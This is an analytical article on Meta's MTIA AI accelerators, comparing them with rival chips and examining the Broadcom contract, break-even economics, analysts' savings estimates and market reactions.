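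Chipmakers' claims about price are hard to compare. Microsoft says Maia 200 does 30% more work per dollar than the latest other hardware in Microsoft's fleet, and Google says the TPU 8i does up to 80% more per dollar than Ironwood, Google's previous chip. Microsoft doesn't name the hardware it used for comparison, so the percentages don't show which chip is cheaper to use. Efficiency claims are also hard to compare, because the number of tokens a chip produces per watt depends heavily on the model, the batch size and how quickly each user needs an answer. InfoQ reports that practitioners questioned the tokens-per-watt figure Microsoft gave when it introduced Maia 300.

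Software determines how much of a chip's peak performance a program can use. The MTIA 400's 15% bandwidth advantage over Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra would disappear if Nvidia's software achieved 60% of peak bandwidth and Meta's only 50%. Nvidia has developed CUDA, its programming system, for almost two decades. Chen and Patel liked using AWS's Trainium3 for training but ran into several bugs, and judged its software far less mature than CUDA. AWS uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated quality checks on that software.

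In the scale-up column, a larger domain is not always a faster one. Gupta and Mugazambi give the example of 1,024 TPUs in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is half of each dimension away, so a message to it needs 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Google gave the TPU 8i a new layout that cuts this maximum to seven, because mixture-of-experts models send tokens between chips all over the system. In Meta's rack, any two of the 72 chips can communicate through the switches without passing data through other accelerators.

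Google's larger domain gives it far more memory on the fast network. The TPU 8i's domain has 1,152 chips. Up to 1,024 of them are active, and together those have about 295 TB of HBM, compared with 20.7 TB in a rack of MTIA 400s. The extra memory would matter most for training or for models with many trillions of parameters.

One-way bandwidth per chip within the domain varies less. It is 0.9 TB/s for Blackwell Ultra, 1.2 TB/s for the MTIA 400, 1.4 TB/s for Maia 200 and 1.8 TB/s for Rubin. The TPU 8i also has 1.2 TB/s if Google's published figure of 19.2 terabits per second counts both directions, as its figure for Ironwood did.

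Traffic between racks could be a weakness of MTIA. Microsoft's Maia 300 uses one Ethernet network for both scale-up and scale-out traffic, including the key-value caches that prefill chips send to decode chips. An MTIA 400 can send only 100 GB/s to other racks. At that rate, the 3.3 GB cache of a 10,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model would take 33 milliseconds to transfer, compared with under 3 milliseconds at the chip's full speed within a rack. Meta can avoid most of this delay by placing the prefill and decode chips in the same rack.

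Meta and Google handle small exchanges between chips in similar ways. The TPU 8i has a *collectives acceleration engine*, a dedicated circuit that combines results from different cores, and Google says it makes these operations up to five times faster on the chip. MTIA's message engines do comparable work between chips. Google made room for the engine by removing the SparseCores, which handle embedding lookups, from the TPU 8i, but kept them on the TPU 8t. Meta instead wants the MTIA 400 and its successors to handle both recommendation and language models.

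### No independent benchmark of MTIA

No outside organisation appears to have published a benchmark result for any MTIA chip. The measurements of the MTIA 200 and 300, including the comparison with Nvidia's H100, all come from Meta.

*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) is an independent survey of accelerators that includes the MTIA 100 and 200. Its peak performance and power figures come from public material rather than tests of the chips, so they can be used to compare Meta's claims with those of other makers but not to confirm them.

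Outsiders can test Trainium and TPUs because Amazon and Google rent them out. Meta would have to give a testing organisation access to MTIA or submit results to a public benchmark. A useful test would run an open language model on a full rack of MTIA 400s and report tokens per second at several response speeds, along with power use. Calculating cost per token would also require a price from Meta.

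### Renting chips out or keeping them

Only Meta uses MTIA. Google, by contrast, has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities, and now lets customers put TPUs in their own data centres (Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Meta itself has become a TPU customer. Amazon rents Trainium to companies such as Anthropic, which uses it to serve its models. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Amazon as a seller of chips from Annapurna Labs, its chip-design division. Microsoft is between Meta and these two companies, because customers use Maia through Microsoft's AI services and outside developers have been offered a preview of the programming tools.

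Renting chips to outside customers spreads the cost of a design over more chips. In the earlier example, a $1 billion design added $2,000 to the cost of each of 500,000 chips. If customers rented another 500,000, the design would add only $1,000 per chip. Meta's fast schedule does the opposite by dividing the company's demand among more designs. If Meta needed a million chips over two years, one design would add $1,000 per chip, while four designs at $1 billion each would add $4,000. Reusing chiplets and racks should lower that figure.

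Meta's own demand may be large enough to make up for its lack of outside customers. In July, chip industry sources said Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centres could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's (Liu, 2026, *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*). Meta also avoids the expense of supporting other companies' models.

Meta's greater disadvantage is probably the risk that its chips will stop suiting its models. If a TPU no longer suits Google's models, Google can rent it to a customer whose models it does suit, but Meta would have to find other work for an unsuitable MTIA chip or leave it idle. Meta also has no outside developers to find faults in its chips or write software for them, although its use of PyTorch, Triton and vLLM lets it benefit from work on those projects.

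### Nvidia's answer to custom chips

Nvidia has responded mainly by releasing faster GPUs every year. Rubin has 2.75 times Blackwell Ultra's memory bandwidth, so a custom chip designed to match one year's GPUs, such as the MTIA 400, can be far behind by the time it enters service.

Nvidia also argues that its GPUs are more versatile. In November 2025, after reports that Meta was in talks to use Google's TPUs, Nvidia said that it was a generation ahead of the industry and that its platform ran every AI model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued in 2024 that competitors' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free, because of the cost of running them.

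Huang's argument holds only if the GPU performs far better than its competitor. Suppose housing and powering either chip costs $10,000 over its life, and the GPU costs another $40,000 to buy. The GPU would have to do five times as much work to match a free chip's cost per unit of work. Rubin has only 1.2 times the MTIA 450's bandwidth and 2.4 times its four-bit speed. The argument is stronger when a company cannot get more power, because slower chips then use power that faster chips could use to serve more users.

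Nvidia has started to sell parts of its system to companies with their own chips. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets them connect their accelerators using Nvidia's scale-up network. AWS said in December 2025 that Trainium4 would support NVLink Fusion, which would let Nvidia earn money from a rack even when the accelerators in it are Amazon's. Meta uses Ethernet for MTIA's scale-up network instead.

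Nvidia is also developing specialised inference hardware, which weakens Meta's argument that GPU makers design for training first. In September 2025, it announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill that replaces HBM with cheaper memory. Three months later, it licensed technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips keep models in fast on-chip SRAM to produce tokens very quickly. Amazon also introduced a chip for faster inference, Trainium3SR, on 1 December 2026 (Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Schilling (2026), in *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, describes it as an SRAM chip. Meta has chosen not to design MTIA for extremely fast responses, so it would need other companies' chips if its products came to depend on that speed.

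## The Broadcom contract, the savings and the investors

Payments to Broadcom make up much of MTIA's cost. On 14 April 2026, the two companies extended their partnership to 2029, according to *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions* (Babu, 2026). Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt of its own chips and called this the first phase of a rollout of several gigawatts. Neither company gave a price, but *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) described the deal as worth billions of dollars.

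Broadcom works on the chips' design and packaging and supplies Ethernet networking. It bases its custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, on a common platform. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Google keeps working with the company because of its high-speed data links, connections between chips, HBM integration and packaging. MTIA uses the same platform, so it probably draws on similar technology.

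Networking is a substantial part of the contract. The 72 chips in an MTIA 400 rack can send about 691 terabits per second to each other, so connecting them would take at least seven of Broadcom's 100-terabit Tomahawk 6 switches. Meta has not said which switches it uses.

Tan had been on Meta's board for two years and agreed to leave when his term expired at the next annual meeting. He then became an adviser on Meta's chip roadmap, so he advises Meta on which chips to build while running Broadcom, the company that sells them to Meta.

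### Which chip is the 2-nanometre one?

Broadcom said the partnership would produce the first custom AI chip made with a 2-nanometre process, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026). Benzinga's *Meta, Broadcom Extend Multi-Year AI Chip Partnership* (2026) called the chip the industry's first 2-nanometre AI accelerator of any kind. That is doubtful because AMD's MI450 also uses a 2-nanometre process and was due to ship in the second half of 2026.

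The MTIA 500 is the most likely candidate for the 2-nanometre chip, which neither company has named. Meta's announcement does not mention 2 nanometres. Converge Digest's *Broadcom Lands Major Meta AI Silicon Win with Multi-Generation MTIA Deal* reports that the initial deployment will include the 2-nanometre chip. In June, Tan said Broadcom would start delivering the first gigawatt in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Meta plans to deploy the MTIA 500 at the end of that year. The MTIA 400 is too early, and Meta plans to start deploying the MTIA 450 before those deliveries begin.

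The chip could also be a successor that Meta has not announced, since the contract runs to 2029 and deliveries of the first gigawatt may continue into 2028.

### How many chips are in a gigawatt?

The table divides 1 gigawatt by each chip's module power. The last two columns assume that 70% of the power goes to the accelerator modules and the rest to host CPUs, switches and cooling.

| Chip | Module power (W) | Chips if modules use all the power | Chips if modules use 70% | Racks of 72 at 70% |
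|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 | 1,200 | 833,000 | 583,000 | 8,100 |
| MTIA 450 | 1,400 | 714,000 | 500,000 | 6,900 |
| MTIA 500 | 1,700 | 588,000 | 412,000 | 5,700 |

If the first gigawatt is made up of MTIA 450s and 500s, it probably amounts to between 400,000 and 500,000 chips. The total could be higher if the gigawatt counts only the accelerators and not everything in the data centre, which Meta has not specified.

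### What Broadcom has told investors since

In June, Tan said Broadcom expected to deploy 3 gigawatts for Meta by the end of 2028. It had already received the order for the first gigawatt, which covers accelerators and networking. Broadcom sells Meta only chips, not complete racks, so Meta has to buy the rest of each system elsewhere.

Tan repeated the 3-gigawatt figure on 2 September and said Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027, according to StatementDog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Song had left open in March which chips Broadcom worked on, but these three are evidently the MTIA 400, 450 and 500.

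Broadcom also expected to begin production shipments of an MTIA chip in its fourth fiscal quarter, which ran from early August to about the start of November. That fits Meta's plan to start manufacturing the MTIA 400 in September, but is harder to reconcile with June's statement that deliveries of the first gigawatt would start in the second half of 2027. Meta may have ordered the MTIA 400s separately, or Broadcom may have brought some deliveries forward. Broadcom will report that quarter's results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026).

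Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for its third quarter, 86% more than a year earlier. AI chips brought in $16.7 billion of that. Tan expected AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028.

Meta is one of the smaller buyers among Broadcom's four largest customers for custom accelerators. Tan expected Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, and OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 5 in 2028. Meta's 3 gigawatts are about a tenth of the roughly 30 that Broadcom's customers want in those two years. If wafers or memory run short, Meta will compete with larger buyers for Broadcom's supply as well as TSMC's.

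On the September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon divided Broadcom's revenue forecast by those 30 gigawatts and got $11–12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Meta's first gigawatt would cost about $11.5 billion, or $23,000 for each MTIA 450 and $28,000 for each MTIA 500, including Broadcom's networking chips. These figures are rough because the rate is an average over six customers and Tan warned that some of the 30 gigawatts might not be deployed in that time.

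Rasgon contrasted this with about $40 billion per gigawatt for a competitor, and Tan replied that custom chips cost less than half as much as GPUs. The comparison may be misleading because Broadcom sells only chips, while the competitor's figure may cover complete systems. Meta's AMD agreement works out to roughly $16.7 billion per gigawatt. Broadcom's chips would be about 31% cheaper than that, but Meta would still have to buy the rest of the rack.

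### When a custom chip pays for itself

Let D be the cost of designing a chip, N the number Meta uses, c the price of each finished chip and e the cost of powering it over its life. A GPU costs G to buy and E to power. If the custom chip does r times as much work as the GPU, it is cheaper when

D/N + c + e < r(G + E)

Both sides give the cost of the same amount of work. Meta breaks even when they are equal, which happens at

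N = D / [r(G + E) − c − e]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chip costs $1.5 billion to design and $20,000 per unit to buy, while a GPU costs $35,000. Each uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, for four years. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each costs about $5,000.

| Work done, compared with a GPU | Saving per chip before design cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
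| 100% | $15,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | $7,000 | 214,000 |
| 70% | $3,000 | 500,000 |
| 60% | −$1,000 | Never |

A modest loss of performance sharply raises the number of chips Meta must make to break even, because a slower chip still costs as much to buy and power. If the chip had 60% of the GPU's performance, Meta would lose money on each one, however many it made.

A price cut by the GPU maker has a similar effect. If the GPU's price fell to $30,000, the break-even volume for a chip with 80% of its performance would rise from 214,000 to 500,000. Meta has to commit to a design about two years before it knows what a competing GPU will cost.

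Half a gigawatt would power about 206,000 MTIA 500s or 250,000 MTIA 450s, close to the break-even volume at 80% performance. Splitting the first gigawatt between two generations might therefore barely pay for both designs or fall slightly short. Reusing chiplets would help by lowering D for the second design.

The price of each chip includes Broadcom's profit. Broadcom's semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 67% in its third quarter, but the company says its custom accelerators have lower margins than its networking chips.

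Meta could keep some of that profit by managing the manufacturing and testing itself. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a team to do this might cost $100 million a year or more. If Meta bought 500,000 chips a year, a $100 million team would pay for itself by saving $200 on each. The team would not replace Broadcom's design work or networking, and Meta would bear more of the risk if something went wrong.

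### The $8.5 billion estimate

In September, Bank of America estimated that MTIA could save Meta about $8.5 billion in 2027. *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports the estimate but doesn't name the analyst. The bank assumed that Meta would spend about $200 billion to deploy 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027, that chips would make up 60% of that spending, and that MTIA would cost about 40% less than other companies' chips.

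Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions gives the savings figure, but they give a much larger one:

$200 billion × 60% × 40% = $48 billion

Meta would save that much if it used MTIA for all the new capacity. To save $8.5 billion, it would have to use MTIA in place of about 18% of the chips, or roughly 1 gigawatt out of 5 to 6. Bank of America therefore probably assumed that Meta would install about as much MTIA capacity in 2027 as it initially ordered from Broadcom.

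The assumed prices are plausible. They imply $20–24 billion per gigawatt for other companies' chips and $12–14 billion for MTIA, slightly more than Rasgon's average for Broadcom's customers. But the saving changes a lot with each assumption.

| Assumption changed | Saving in 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion |
| MTIA is 20% cheaper instead of 40% | $4.2 billion |
| Half as much MTIA capacity arrives in 2027 | $4.2 billion |
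| New capacity costs $22 billion per gigawatt | $5.1 billion |

The second change is realistic, because Broadcom said in June that it would start delivering the first gigawatt only in the second half of 2027. The MTIA 400s that Meta receives before then could make up some of the difference.

The last row uses the bank's earlier figure. In July, Bank of America estimated that Meta's new capacity would cost about $22 billion per gigawatt, down from its previous assumption of $45 billion, according to AllMind's *The real reason Meta shares are surging*, a machine-written summary. The September assumptions imply $33–40 billion per gigawatt. The July figure matches Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 divided by the 6.5 gigawatts it was expected to add that year. That calculation is crude because Meta may rent capacity or pay for it in a different year.

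It is also unclear whether "40% cheaper" refers to the price of a chip or the cost of doing the same work. If it refers to the price, and an MTIA chip does 80% as much work as the GPU it replaces, Meta saves only 25% on the hardware for that work. If the chip does 60% as much, Meta saves nothing. Meta's one published cost comparison found an average saving of 44%, but it covers recommendation inference on the much smaller MTIA 200, so it provides little support for an estimate about the MTIA 450 and 500.

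The assumptions Duprey lists do not include design costs. If Meta spent $1.5 billion on each of two new designs, the first-year saving would fall from $8.5 billion to $5.5 billion, although Meta could keep using the designs in later years.

Duprey expects lower chip costs to directly improve Meta's operating results, but companies spread the cost of servers over several years. If the cost is spread over five years, buying $8.5 billion less would reduce annual expenses by $1.7 billion, though the effect on Meta's cash would come sooner.

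### Doubts about Meta's chip spending

Ma and Martin-Prin's article, published two months before the bank's estimate, gives reasons to expect smaller savings. They report that Meta paid more than $2.5 billion for the chip start-up Rivos and that about 30% of the Rivos engineers who joined Meta later lost their jobs. At a saving of $7,000 per chip, Meta would need about another 357,000 chips to recover $2.5 billion.

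Meta wanted Rivos partly for its processor technology, which works more like an Nvidia GPU. It planned to use that technology in Olympus, the training chip it reportedly cancelled. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta is now keeping its existing architecture through an "MTIA 600" and has started another project with Rivos technology, called Phoebe. Meta plans to send Phoebe for manufacture in 2028, though some employees expect the company to cancel it too. Much of this account comes from unnamed current and former employees, and Meta has not confirmed it.

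The article's best evidence that custom hardware can cost more comes from Nvidia servers. Meta ordered its GB200 racks with one GPU for each CPU instead of the usual two, because recommendation models need a lot of CPU capacity and memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that this raised the total cost of ownership by 14% compared with the standard version. Language models made little use of the extra CPUs, so Meta's generative AI teams got more expensive systems that suited them less well.

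MTIA could have the same problem, since Meta wants the MTIA 400 and its successors to run both kinds of model. Hardware that only recommendation models use adds to the cost of every chip that Meta assigns to language models. Ma and colleagues also write that Meta's habit of cancelling designs has led some suppliers to prioritize Amazon's and Google's chips, which could raise Meta's costs or delay its deliveries.

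### How the shares moved

Broadcom's shares rose about 3% after the April announcement, while Meta's barely moved. Both companies made the announcement after the US market closed, so the first reaction came in after-hours trading. Babu reported a 3.5% gain for Broadcom, and Benzinga reported a 3.02% gain to $392.26.

Meta's shares had risen 4.41% in regular trading that day, before the announcement, so the Broadcom deal cannot explain the rise unless the news had leaked.

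Benzinga's figures imply that Broadcom's shares rose about $11.50 after hours. With 4.94 billion shares, that added roughly $57 billion to the company's market value, about five times the revenue from the first gigawatt at Rasgon's rate. Investors may have been counting on the later gigawatts, or may have seen the deal as a sign that other customers would order more. After-hours prices come from relatively few trades and can reverse the next morning.

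A fair measure of the reaction would subtract the part of the gain that came from the wider market. If Broadcom's shares usually rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%, and the market rose 1% on other news that day, the Meta deal could account for only 2 percentage points of a 3.5% gain.

The March announcement is harder to test in this way. Griffin and Ludlow published their report at 10 a.m. in New York on 11 March, half an hour after trading began, so any full-day change would also reflect trades made before the news. Meta had also told investors about its plans for custom training chips a week earlier, and had already signed its large GPU agreements with Nvidia and AMD.

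Nvidia would lose little revenue even if the first gigawatt of MTIA chips entirely replaced GPUs. Under Bank of America's assumptions, GPUs for that gigawatt would cost $20–24 billion, which is about 5% of a year's revenue at Nvidia's latest quarterly rate of $115.8 billion. Any effect on Nvidia's share price would be hard to separate from ordinary daily movements.

Later price changes are also hard to attribute. AllMind credits a rise in Meta's shares in July to lower infrastructure costs rather than to its new AI model, but offers no way to separate the two. Meta's shares gained 18% in the month to 17 September, the day Duprey reported the savings estimate, but only 3% of that came in the final week.

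Broadcom's shares fell about 1% to around $360 after its September results, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, even though Tan had raised the AI revenue forecast and confirmed the plans for Meta. By 17 September they were at $350.10, about 8% below their price before the April announcement.
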